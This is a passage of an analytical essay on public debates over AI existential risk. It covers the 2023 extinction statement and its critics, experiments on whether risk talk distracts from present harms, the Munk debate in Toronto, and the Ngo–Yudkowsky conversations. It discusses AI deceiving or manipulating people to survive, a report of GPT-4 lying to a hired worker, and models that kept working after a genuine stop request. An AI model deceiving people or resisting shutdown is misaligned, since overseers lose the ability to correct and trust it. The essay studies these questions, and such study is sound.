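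Many people also read the statement as advertising. Gizmodo wrote that the AI business wanted people to focus on extinction, partly because the worry was worth considering and partly because it drew attention from harms that AI was already causing. An executive who says that a product might end the world is also saying that it is very powerful. The signatories' motives matter more here than motives normally do in judging whether a claim is true, because the statement contains no argument and relies on readers' trust in the people who signed it. A reader might therefore reasonably give less weight to Altman's signature. That reasoning does not obviously apply to the many academics on the list, and it would also have to apply to the other side, since LeCun worked for Meta and Ng's businesses depend on enthusiasm for AI.

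### The statements against it

In July the BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published an open letter that more than 1,300 people signed. It said AI was not an existential threat to humanity and would be a force for good if people got the critical decisions about its development and use right. The letter called for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international cooperation and properly funded regulation.

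The first half sounds like it flatly contradicts the extinction statement, but the second half adds a condition. A person who thinks that AI will be safe if we make the right decisions, and dangerous if we do not, could sign both. The BCS gave no probability and no argument that AI could not cause extinction, so readers have to take its letter on trust, as they do the extinction statement. The BCS is also open to the same suspicion of self-interest, since it certifies computing professionals and would benefit if more people had to be certified. Its chief executive said that British technologists did not believe in a nightmare of evil robot overlords, a scenario the extinction statement had not mentioned.

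Mozilla organised a joint statement on AI safety and openness, published on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. LeCun and Ng signed it. The signatories accepted that people can abuse openly available models, but said that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called openness, transparency and broad access a "global priority", repeating a phrase from the May statement. They also rejected the idea that tight control of models by their owners is the only way to prevent society-wide harm.

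Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement had said that tight, proprietary control of AI models was the only way to prevent large-scale harm, which is the idea the Mozilla statement rejects. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, wanted outside auditors and regulators, and the closest it came to asking for such control was a request for ways to track leaked models. Still, it is unfair to call the Mozilla statement a straw man, because it names no opponent and some people in the policy debate that autumn did want to restrict the release of models. The statement moves the discussion from whether there is a danger to who should control the technology while people deal with it. Someone very worried about extinction might take either side on that question.

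### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Almost every critic argued that worrying about existential risk drew attention away from present harms. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that such worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from urgent problems. Ng said they distracted from "the real and present risks", and Melanie Mitchell made the same argument on stage in Toronto that June. In August, Bender and Hanna's *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype* (2023) listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and called these the real threat, as opposed to the imagined potential to wipe out humanity. The list is good evidence that AI does harm now, but it is not evidence about extinction. By calling one threat "real" and the other "imagined", Bender and Hanna assumed a conclusion about the risk while arguing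 about priorities.

A June editorial in Nature had used similar language, asking people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday and turn to "actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. A risk can be actual before it does any damage. A house with faulty wiring has an actual risk of fire even on days it doesn't burn. Price's principle justifies some attention to extinction, but leaves open whether that attention comes at the expense of something else.

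Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of this factual question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

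Three of the four groups of participants read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks and the third about benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

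The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If attention to one danger takes attention from another, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *P* |
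|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

*P* is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses tested. Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction from the one the distraction charge implies. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, where *P* was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A critic could cite this result, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the third experiment rules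 out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. People in every group of that experiment also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a reader who learns about extinction stops caring about discrimination. But participants saw five headlines once, after a year of heavy news coverage of the subject, so the experiments measure the effect of a little more exposure. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about everything, whereas a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose.

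Some on the worried side claimed more than this. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, said that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The post treated a finding about survey answers as a finding about politics, newspapers and money, the kind of shift in scope that the worried side often complains about.

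Whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions from present harms is still an open question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments don't answer how such talk affects agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms harder to see. Testing this would require comparing bills, grants or hours of committee time before and after the spring of 2023. The Bletchley summit shows that governments had begun to take catastrophic risk seriously, but not that they would otherwise have spent the time on facial recognition.

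Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction created the hype, since ChatGPT's success could have produced both the investment and the fear. They find the charge most plausible where technology executives use their prominence to resist regulation and recommend self-regulation. As evidence against deliberate misdirection, they cite OpenAI agreements that restricted what people could say about harms of every kind. A company that wanted the public to talk about extinction would have had no reason to restrict that topic too.

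If warnings about extinction are meant to distract people from present harms, they may not do it very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. This agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi's participants said worried them. It also suggests that campaigners who fear extinction and want public support for strict rules may have practical reasons to talk about present harms.

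The charge continued after 2023. In May 2026 Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported that Bender had told the BBC that companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of labour. This is a claim about what companies intend, so a survey of newspaper readers cannot settle it, though internal documents might. Even if those documents proved that a company had exaggerated the danger to sell its product, critics should still respond to the reasons other people had for signing.

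## June 2023: the Munk Debate in Toronto

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, the Canadian public debate series Munk Debates filled Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall for a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Bengio argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

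Each speaker had six minutes to open and a shorter turn to rebut, according to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). All four then talked for about 40 minutes with the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, before making closing statements. Tegmark opened, followed by LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*. That summary is machine-made and garbles names (LeCun appears once as "John Lacun"), so it is more reliable for the order of events than for exact words. The audience's vote moved three points towards the sceptics, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

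### What each speaker held

The interviews in The Hub, which Griffiths recorded just before the debate, give each position in the speaker's own words.

Tegmark described three routes to disaster, which were an AI with the wrong goal, misuse and competition. He compared an AI with the wrong goal to people who cut down a rainforest for money and drive a species extinct as a by-product. His example of misuse was an American mass shooter with an obedient AI. In the third route, competition rewards companies, armies and governments for replacing people with AI until people have no control over the economy and are no longer needed in it. Tegmark called this the most obvious route, though people rarely discuss it.

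No single safeguard covers all three. A machine that always obeyed its owner would prevent the rainforest case, but it would also obey the mass shooter, and companies would hand over decisions to it more readily. Tegmark also thought AI would make other dangers worse. He imagined a system that does a year's research in nine hours, about a thousand times as fast as people, and said that anyone who wanted a new bioweapon would simply ask it for one.

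Bengio began with misuse. He said that once AI smarter than people is easy to get, it is "almost certain" that someone will give it instructions that lead to catastrophe, through malice or misunderstanding. He then turned to loss of control, arguing from instrumental convergence that a system that needs to survive may need to control its surroundings, including people, and so might try to please or fool them. Bengio moved quickly from what would be useful to an AI to what it would do, a step that Thorstad later attacked. But he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. He compared the systems of the time to an impulsive person who blurts things out, and said they lacked the ability to think before acting.

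LeCun relied mainly on his comparison with turbojets. But he also said that the language models of the time were "intrinsically unsafe", and would still be unsafe if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence, which he did not believe it would. His confidence therefore depended partly on a technical forecast. He agreed with Tegmark that if this forecast was wrong, the result would be dangerous unless people stopped in time.

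Mitchell thought that machines of this kind were not in sight. People learn about the world by acting on it from infancy, and much of what they learn never gets written down, so she doubted that a system trained on text could know the same things. She also complained about hype, such as a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker. Mitchell had looked into it and said a human had guided the model with prompts, suggested hiring someone and typed everything in. This is a useful correction about how independent GPT-4 was, but the motion was not about GPT-4.

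Mitchell thought the only plausible danger came from people who wanted to do harm, and she doubted that AI would give them a uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity. They would still have to get through the layers of institutions and technology that protect a complex society. She accepted that AI could spread disinformation, magnify bias and perhaps disrupt economies.

Mitchell also used a narrower definition than the moderator, describing an existential risk as something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity". Griffiths had told her that the term includes damage that prevents civilisation from ever returning to its earlier path. An argument that AI will not kill everyone does not address Tegmark's third route, in which people lose control, unless that loss of control also leads to extinction. Griffiths raised a version of this route later in the interview, and Mitchell answered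 it directly, saying that AI would not become capable or independent enough "in any near future".

### Two sceptics who disagreed with each other

LeCun and Mitchell opposed the same motion for reasons that did not fit together.

| Speaker | Is AI smarter than people in sight? | Would it be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Possibly very soon | Yes, unless regulation catches up |
| Bengio | Unknown, perhaps 3 years or 30 | Yes, through misuse or loss of control |
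| LeCun | It will come, but needs new inventions | No, people will build it to be subservient or not build it |
| Mitchell | No | It would understand what people meant |

LeCun's timeline for such AI is less clear than his opponents made it sound. Bengio told The Hub that LeCun, too, thought it could come "in just a few years", and Tegmark believed that LeCun had shortened his estimate. But at a press event in Paris nine days before the debate, LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, and that this would not happen for many years (Fortune, 2023). He may have had ten or twenty years in mind, which would reconcile most of these accounts. In all of them, he expected the machines that Mitchell thought were too speculative to plan for.

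Mitchell disputed the first step of the argument for existential risk, that people can build such AI, and LeCun disputed the second, that it may pursue the wrong objective. In an invented example, one sceptic gives a 2 per cent chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if they do. Another gives 90 per cent and 1 per cent, so their overall estimates of the risk are almost the same, at 1 per cent and 0.9 per cent. Evidence of fast progress could greatly raise the first sceptic's estimate, but the second already expects fast progress and would need a reason to doubt the safety plan. Someone who combined the second sceptic's 90 per cent with the first's 50 per cent would put the risk at 45 per cent.

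Tegmark and Bengio therefore needed two rebuttals, and a good answer to one opponent could sound as if they had not listened to the other. When Bengio said recent progress had surprised him, he was addressing Mitchell's doubt, but LeCun could accept that progress and still say that engineers would cope. LeCun and Mitchell did not have to settle their disagreement, since either argument was enough to oppose the motion.

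The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and agreed with the sceptics. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, he wrote that Bengio and Mitchell "actually agreed with one another more than they realised" and differed mainly in optimism. He was partly right, because both thought current systems lacked important parts of human thinking and both welcomed regulation. But Bengio thought the missing parts might arrive within a few years, which was reason enough for him to prepare. Gans also wrote that LeCun made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to solve the problems, though Gans's own worries were about the near term.

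### "Not zero" against "negligible"

The speakers disagreed greatly about the size of the risk, but the words they used for it were compatible. One viewer's notes, *Munk Debate on AI*, quote Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". A risk of one in 100 million is above zero, and most people would neglect it, so on these words alone both men could be right.

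Tegmark asked only for agreement that the risk from AI was "not zero", though von Wendt, who was on his side, understood him to mean more than 10 per cent. In a comment below the post, von Wendt recalled that LeCun had compared the risk to that of an asteroid, and that Tegmark had put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. Tegmark thought the risk from AI was higher than that. With 8 billion people alive, a risk of one in 100 million means 80 expected deaths, and a risk of 10 per cent means 800 million. By asking only for "not zero", Tegmark made the motion easier to defend, but he repeated the equivocation over "poses a threat" from the worried side and gave up the claim that distinguished him from his opponents.

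LeCun's comparison has problems too. Astronomers can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a similar record for superintelligence. The odds of an asteroid strike also depend on the period of time. One in 100 million a year is about one in a million over a century, and the accounts of the debate do not give the period Tegmark had in mind. Mitchell would not give a number, according to von Wendt.

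Von Wendt, though a sympathetic listener, originally gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 per cent in a table of the speakers' positions. A commenter, evidently Bengio himself, explained that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. Most of those who raised their hands had little or no background in AI safety. The existential risk would be that figure multiplied by the chance of disaster if superhuman AI arrives. If that chance were one in five, the risk would be 2 to 10 per cent.

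### Does a safety plan concede the danger?

Bengio's reply to LeCun showed more clearly where the disagreement lay. LeCun had proposed what he calls objective-driven AI, which would choose actions that satisfy built-in objectives and safety constraints, including something like empathy. According to the viewer's notes, Bengio replied that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem must believe that "there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

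Bengio was right that LeCun accepted that there was a problem. But the remaining risk could still be small if LeCun had good reason to expect his safeguards to work, just as dykes keep the risk of flooding small for the Dutch.

LeCun's interview with The Hub supports a better argument for Bengio than the one from the notes. LeCun said he had found a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." The second remark does not follow from the first. It is reasonable only if someone is bound to find another solution, or if people will hold back until they have one.

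LeCun did expect people to hold back. He cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, two very promising ideas that people gave up as too dangerous. Both are fair examples of restraint, but engineers did not abandon Orion entirely by choice. The rocket would have flown by setting off nuclear bombs behind it, and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space did much to end the project. Orion therefore supports Bengio's case for regulation as well as LeCun's confidence in restraint.

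The philosopher Erez Firt criticised LeCun's position in Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*. He cited Chernobyl, sunken submarines and baby formula that killed children as cases where people intended to build something safe and failed. He also doubted LeCun's plan to start with a machine as clever as a cat and check its safety at each step up to human level, because a clever enough system might manipulate the people testing it. He thought artificial emotions would be a poor way to control a machine, since one without a human body or upbringing would probably not have human feelings.

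These objections answer LeCun's argument, but Firt described its purpose less fairly. He wrote that LeCun was arguing against the need for research and investment in AI safety. Yet LeCun had told The Hub that making AI safe would be a "difficult, arduous engineering project" and that he had given it a lot of thought. LeCun opposed preparing for machines whose design nobody knew, so his objection concerned when safety work becomes useful.

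### Understanding a request and caring about it

Mitchell's most distinctive argument addressed a familiar scenario in which people ask a superintelligent AI to stop climate change and it does so by killing everyone. She called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, according to Video Highlight. She argued that a machine smarter than humans in every respect would need common sense, including an understanding of what people mean by their requests. A machine that killed everyone to cool the planet would lack that understanding, so it would not be superintelligent.

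Mitchell had made the argument before, when she and Russell appeared on the Munk Debates' podcast in February 2021 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). The motion was nearly the same, that the pursuit of "true AI" is one of today's great existential risks. According to a listener's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on some simple task would lack common sense. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as good ones, and that it is very hard to write everything people value into one objective.

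The listener thought that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful. Mitchell's use is good English, since we might hesitate to call a company intelligent if it ruthlessly pursued one short-sighted aim, however powerful it became. But the danger does not depend on how we define the word. If we reserve "intelligent" for machines that respect what we want, the question becomes whether people might build a machine that is extremely capable but not intelligent in that sense.

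The usual reply is that someone can understand what others want without caring about it. A grown daughter may know exactly what career her parents hoped she would choose, and why, and still choose another. Likewise, an AI could know what its makers meant even if training had given it a different goal. Knowing more about their wishes would then only help it predict what they would do.

Mitchell's objection does, however, apply to an argument Bengio had made. He had told The Hub that a mismatch between what people ask for and what they intend could lead to actions that "maybe the AI doesn't realize is really bad for us". Failing to realise something so obvious would be a strange weakness in a superintelligence. But the objection doesn't apply to Tegmark's rainforest example, because loggers may know that a species lives in the trees and still cut them down.

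Probably no one made this reply properly in Toronto. A commenter on von Wendt's post listed it among the opportunities that Tegmark and Bengio missed. According to Video Highlight, a speaker did call it naive to expect that a smarter AI will care about humans, with extinct mammoths as the example. But the remark came well after Mitchell's opening statement, in a discussion of whether intelligence is good in itself, so the audience may not have recognized it as an answer to her.

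Later tests on real models give some evidence that a model can understand an instruction without obeying it. Some of the models that Biyani and colleagues tested kept working after confirming that a request to stop was genuine. These failures refute only the idea that understanding guarantees obedience.

### Byrnes's five complaints

Five days after the debate, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who supported the motion, listed five ways he thought the two sides had talked past each other. His list is a good place to start because he also criticised his own side, though the record supports some of his complaints better than others.

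Byrnes thought the speakers differed over whether to count future safety work when judging the danger. In his comparison, residents hardly see a citywide fire as a threat because the fire service prevents it, but the fire chief worries about it constantly. This matches what LeCun and Bengio said, and Byrnes was right that it does not apply to Mitchell. He considered the difference a minor source of confusion, but it probably mattered more than that, because Bengio's main reply to LeCun depended on it. The comparison is also a little unfair to LeCun, who designs AI systems and spoke more like a fire chief who thinks the job is manageable.

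Byrnes also complained that everyone kept changing the subject to when dangerous AI would arrive, or whether language models would lead to it. The motion specified neither a date nor a technology. If astronomers found a meteor that would hit the Earth in 2123, he argued, people would call it an existential threat today. The speakers did spend a lot of time on these subjects in the interviews, although Griffiths introduced several of them. Arrival dates are still relevant to Mitchell's position, because she doubted that anyone had identified an existential threat in the first place.

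Byrnes was especially annoyed that Bengio seemed to concede that AI is worth worrying about only if it will arrive within twenty years. Bengio may have given that impression on stage, but he rejected the idea in his interview. "Even if it was 20 years into the future, I would be worried," he said, and he pointed out that people had already spent decades doing little about climate change.

Another complaint was that both sides used arguments partly for the mood they created. This is hard to test, since a remark can set a mood and make a point at once, but there are examples on both sides. Tegmark spoke to The Hub about "risk denialism" and compared his critics to the characters who dismiss a comet in the film *Don't Look Up*. Mitchell said it was "great marketing" to call your system powerful enough to destroy humanity. Neither remark helps to estimate the risk. Von Wendt thought Tegmark and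 Bengio were always polite on stage while Mitchell repeatedly attacked them, but Tegmark could be just as dismissive, as he was in his interview.

Byrnes's complaint about policy is the easiest to confirm. A person can think AI is dangerous and still oppose a ban, as Byrnes did with the proposed limit on large training runs. In the interviews, Tegmark moved from discussing the danger to discussing drug regulation, and Mitchell warned that talk of extinction could cause humanity to lose some of AI's benefits. The viewer who took notes suggested the organisers should have chosen a motion about slowing research or releasing models openly. Either motion would have made policy the subject and required LeCun to defend a proposal instead of a word like "negligible".

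The last complaint was about Mitchell's claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Byrnes replied first that by this logic every problem distracts from every other. He added that some present and future problems have common causes, such as the difficulty of seeing what a trained model is doing, and that the argument assumes the motion is false. This third reply is the best, because if the chance of extinction were above 10 per cent, as Byrnes believed, it would deserve attention even if other causes got somewhat less. His first reply overlooks that money and legislators' time are limited.

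### What would count as evidence

Two sceptics, Tim Scarfe and David Foster, made almost the opposite complaint on the podcast MLST. They argued that the debate contained too little about what current systems could and could not do. They thought Tegmark gave no believable account of how AI would kill everyone, and they criticised LeCun, who was on their side of the motion, for being too general. Mitchell was the only speaker they strongly agreed with.

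Their criticism of Tegmark has some merit. His three routes describe kinds of disaster but leave out many of the steps, and a skeptical listener can reasonably ask for them. Still, a missing step is not evidence that no step exists. A weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which move will decide the game. But that certainty comes from thousands of earlier games that grandmasters won, and there are no earlier games against a superintelligence to learn from.

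Scarfe and Foster also argued against two claims that the other side had not made. They concluded that no speaker had shown that today's AI poses an existential threat, but Bengio had said that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself. They criticised Bengio for speculating that machines would necessarily develop a desire for self-preservation. In his interview, he had called survival a useful subgoal for almost any goal, which does not require a machine to have a desire to survive. LeCun had misread Russell in the same way four years earlier.

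They wanted "extraordinary evidence" before anyone restricted research. Tegmark put the burden of proof on companies instead. He told The Hub that a company has to persuade experts that a medicine is safe before selling it, and that AI should work the same way. These demands are compatible because they concern different questions. A regulator can refuse to approve a medicine without believing that it kills people. To show that AI will probably cause a disaster, however, Tegmark needs evidence beyond a company's failure to prove safety.

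Byrnes joined this argument with a thought experiment in which a fleet of alien spaceships approaches the Earth. Nobody would have a tested mathematical model of what the aliens would do, yet it would be silly to call the danger negligible. He was answering Mitchell, who seemed to him to demand mathematical models already validated by data. That looks like an exaggeration, since in the accounts of the debate she asks for scientific evidence and empirical data, and complains about "unfounded speculations". The example does show that people can take a danger seriously without a model of it. But everyone in the example can see the fleet, while Mitchell objected that she saw no such evidence of the danger from AI.

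Gans thought the sceptics had missed their best arguments. He asked why a superintelligence would fight humans when most of the universe's resources lie elsewhere and humans could do it little harm if it left them alone. He also argued that an AI about to improve itself would face the same control problem that humans face, because the new version might turn on the old one, and that this would slow its self-improvement. Finally, he asked why, if other civilisations had built murderous superintelligences, none had reached us.

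The point about self-improvement is the most useful of these, because it gives even a selfish machine a reason to delay. The argument from the missing aliens is weaker, since there may be few civilisations close enough for us to notice. Gans also offered the reassurance that a superintelligence would not fight people but might use "some other control mechanisms" on them, probably without their noticing. Many on the worried side would call such control an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

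### The forecasts in late 2026

LeCun and Mitchell each made a claim about the future of AI that readers can now begin to check. LeCun bet that the kind of language model in use in 2023, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, would disappear within five years and be replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan. The five years end in June 2028, so he has not lost yet, but as of December 2026 he seems likely to. The leading AI systems are still language models. They have also become much better at reasoning and planning, an improvement LeCun expected from their replacements. They improved through extra training and by working through problems in writing before they answer.

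At a later World Economic Forum session, a speaker, evidently LeCun, said that the techniques behind language models do not work for predicting video, an ability he considered necessary for understanding the physical world. He said the new techniques he was working on at Meta "may take a few years". This claim is narrower than the bet, and language models' success with text and code does not refute it. If he is right, another method may yet overtake language models, but if that happened in 2030 it would be too late for the bet.

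LeCun's argument about safety also depended on this forecast. He had said that language models scaled up to human level would be intrinsically unsafe, but that he was not worried because people would abandon them. Companies have kept scaling them up and given them more to do. Anyone who accepted both claims in 2023 should be more worried now, unless later work on controlling these models has shown that he was wrong to call them unsafe.

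Mitchell's forecast is harder to score. According to other people's accounts, she ruled out such AI for the "foreseeable future", and Byrnes noted that she did not say how many years that was. In the interview she said that AI would not become capable and autonomous enough "in any near future" to replace every aspect of what people do. That forecast, as worded, has held so far, but it would also hold if AI had replaced nearly every aspect.

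Her reasons have held up less well. She said that in the CAPTCHA test, GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web without a human typing for it. AI agents now browse the web, buy things, and write and run software for hours with little supervision. She also doubted that systems trained on language could have the kind of knowledge people get from experience. They may still lack it, but it has turned out to be less necessary for difficult intellectual work than her argument suggested. AI has since proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. These advances make "not in sight" a much weaker reason to dismiss the possibility that AI will escape human control, though they don't show that it will.

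The worried side's shortest forecasts were also wrong. Tegmark told The Hub that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years or even one, and used this to argue that the matter was "very imminent". Two years later, superhuman intelligence had not arrived. Bengio's forecast of three to thirty years will take until 2053 to test, but he said he would want to start preparing at either end of the range.

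## 2021 to 2024: long written and recorded conversations

The speakers in Toronto each had a few minutes to persuade a full hall. In a longer conversation with fewer listeners, people can ask what a claim means before they answer it. Yudkowsky had such conversations in 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. Hanson had one in 2024 with the podcaster Liron Shapira. The participants still misread one another often, but they caught many of the mistakes, sometimes within a minute.

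Ngo and Christiano both take existential risk from AI seriously, and they argued with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment would be and how suddenly AI would become powerful. Their misreadings are therefore hard to blame on hostility or ignorance of the arguments.

### A typed conversation with corrected summaries

Ngo and Yudkowsky began a written conversation on the chat service Discord on 5 September 2021. Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, moderated, and a few other people could read and comment. MIRI later published almost all of the conversation, changing little except typos, a few confusing sentences and the order of some messages.

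After the first session, Ngo summarised both positions in a shared document so that Yudkowsky could correct it. Ngo wrote that, in Yudkowsky's view, alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". Ngo changed the wording to "very far from adequate", which was gloomier but kept the word "will". Yudkowsky explained that he was predicting what would happen if people carried on as they were, and that they could still do something else. Ngo added "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted the sentence.

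Ngo needed three versions and two days to summarise Yudkowsky's view, although he was trying hard to be fair. His first version was a scope shift, because it turned a warning about the present course into a prediction that any course would fail. An opponent writing a summary without Yudkowsky's help would have had nobody to point this out.

Yudkowsky also asked readers not to describe anything he said as his "main idea" or "primary argument". He wanted them to write that he "replied that" such and such, because what he stresses depends on where the other person gets stuck. A reader can see the reply but has to guess its place in his thinking. His advice is good for reporting anyone's half of a conversation, but readers also need to know which arguments a conclusion rests on, and they can't learn that from a list of replies.

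It was mostly Ngo who checked whether he had understood the other side. When he asked Yudkowsky to summarise his position in return, Yudkowsky said he was not sure he could do so "in a non-straw way". This was honest, but it left Ngo unable to tell whether Yudkowsky had understood him. Ngo had also said less about his own position. Later that month, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he wrote that he had spent much of the debate "poking" Yudkowsky about his views, and set out more of his own.

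### Did Yudkowsky lean too heavily on one idea?

In their third session, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too much on "a very powerful abstraction", recursive self-improvement, and had given too little attention to how well such abstractions apply in a messy world. AI had since made great progress without redesigning itself, through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data.

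Ngo thought Yudkowsky was now making the same mistake with consequentialism, by which they meant choosing actions for the outcomes they lead to, whether or not the agent thinks of it that way. Yudkowsky expected any AI capable of very hard tasks to work like this, and he thought that would make it dangerous. Ngo thought AI might become far better than people at science before it became good at pursuing large goals over long periods.

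Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing a wrong argument about the right subject from a right argument about the wrong subject. A company might worry about how its app will cope with a million users, then fail because it cannot hire enough programmers to build the app. Its ideas about handling that many users may still have been sound. Similarly, he said, his claims about self-improvement could be true even though AI had first advanced in "a more boring way", through much more computing power.

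Ngo restated this answer, then pointed out that Yudkowsky's forecast from self-improvement also needed the premise that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. With that premise included, Ngo said, the argument was simply incorrect. Yudkowsky conceded this within 24 minutes, answering "Sure" and adding that people should learn to say such premises out loud.

A few minutes later, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was misreading his old arguments. He said he had "always" claimed that self-improvement would make an already capable AI much more capable, not that it would bring AI to human level. His 2008 posts only partly support this, because in them he treated an AI reaching human level without much self-improvement as the less likely case. So Ngo was right that Yudkowsky had given self-improvement too much weight, though he would have been wrong to say that Yudkowsky saw it as the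 only route to human-level AI.

Someone who has overrated one abstraction deserves less trust about the next, but none of this shows that Yudkowsky was wrong about consequentialism. To show that, Ngo still needed evidence about how capable AI systems choose their actions.

The written record helped clear up another misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had said that humanity's hope lay in a "miracle", and Ngo took this to mean an event with a negligible chance of happening. Yudkowsky meant a surprise that people should prepare for. Ngo found where Yudkowsky had said this in the transcript, and asked whether the chance of being saved this way was above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky said it was less, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of a miracle. Ngo then said he was much less sure how far they disagreed about how AI would think.

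### The turn at which they left the question

The same session went badly after a break. Ngo asked what evidence supported expected utility theory, which describes an agent that weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. He wanted examples of predictions that people had derived from the theory in advance and that had turned out to be correct.

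Yudkowsky said the theory predicts that people want some things more than others and pursue them in ways they think are likely to work. Ngo replied that everyone already knew this, and that people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general intelligence, so anyone forecasting AI has to reason from familiar facts. Up to this point they were disagreeing about evidence, and both had reasonable arguments.

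Then Yudkowsky said that he did not live in a world where, without detailed advance predictions, "you ought to cuddle up into a ball" and rely on wordless intuition. Ngo had not recommended this, and replied that he had only called the lack of predictions a large warning sign. From then on they argued about how humble a person should be instead of whether the theory applied to AI.

Soares noticed that they were going in a circle and suggested that each man paraphrase the other's position until the other was satisfied. Yudkowsky said he would find this harder than usual because "epistemic helplessness" was painful to type out, and so repeated the description Ngo had just rejected. Ngo liked the suggestion but was also happy to move on, and they did. They had used this kind of check earlier to make a small correction to a sentence, but skipped it here even though one of them had badly misunderstood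 the other's position.

Yudkowsky later made a better objection when he asked whether Ngo had also demanded advance predictions from an essay by Christiano that Ngo had just brought up. Ngo did not answer, though the question was a fair test of whether he applied his standard evenly.

Soares had more success when they discussed governments. Ngo said that one possible lesson of Covid was that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid a small risk. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning insane. Within a minute, Soares warned Yudkowsky that he might be misunderstanding Ngo's reasoning. Ngo explained that he had offered an optimistic reading of the pandemic to show that Yudkowsky was picking out the pessimistic ones, and that he was not making a forecast.

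The written format also let Yudkowsky correct himself. He had written that he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. In November he added that he should have written he "would not be the least bit surprised" by it. Quotations of the first remark should include this correction. The original forecast was wrong, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The corrected version is much harder to test because it is consistent with almost any outcome.

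At the end of the session, Ngo said he had a fairly good outline of Yudkowsky's views and had not yet changed his mind much. He thought their disagreement depended to a surprising extent on how fast AI would take off.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

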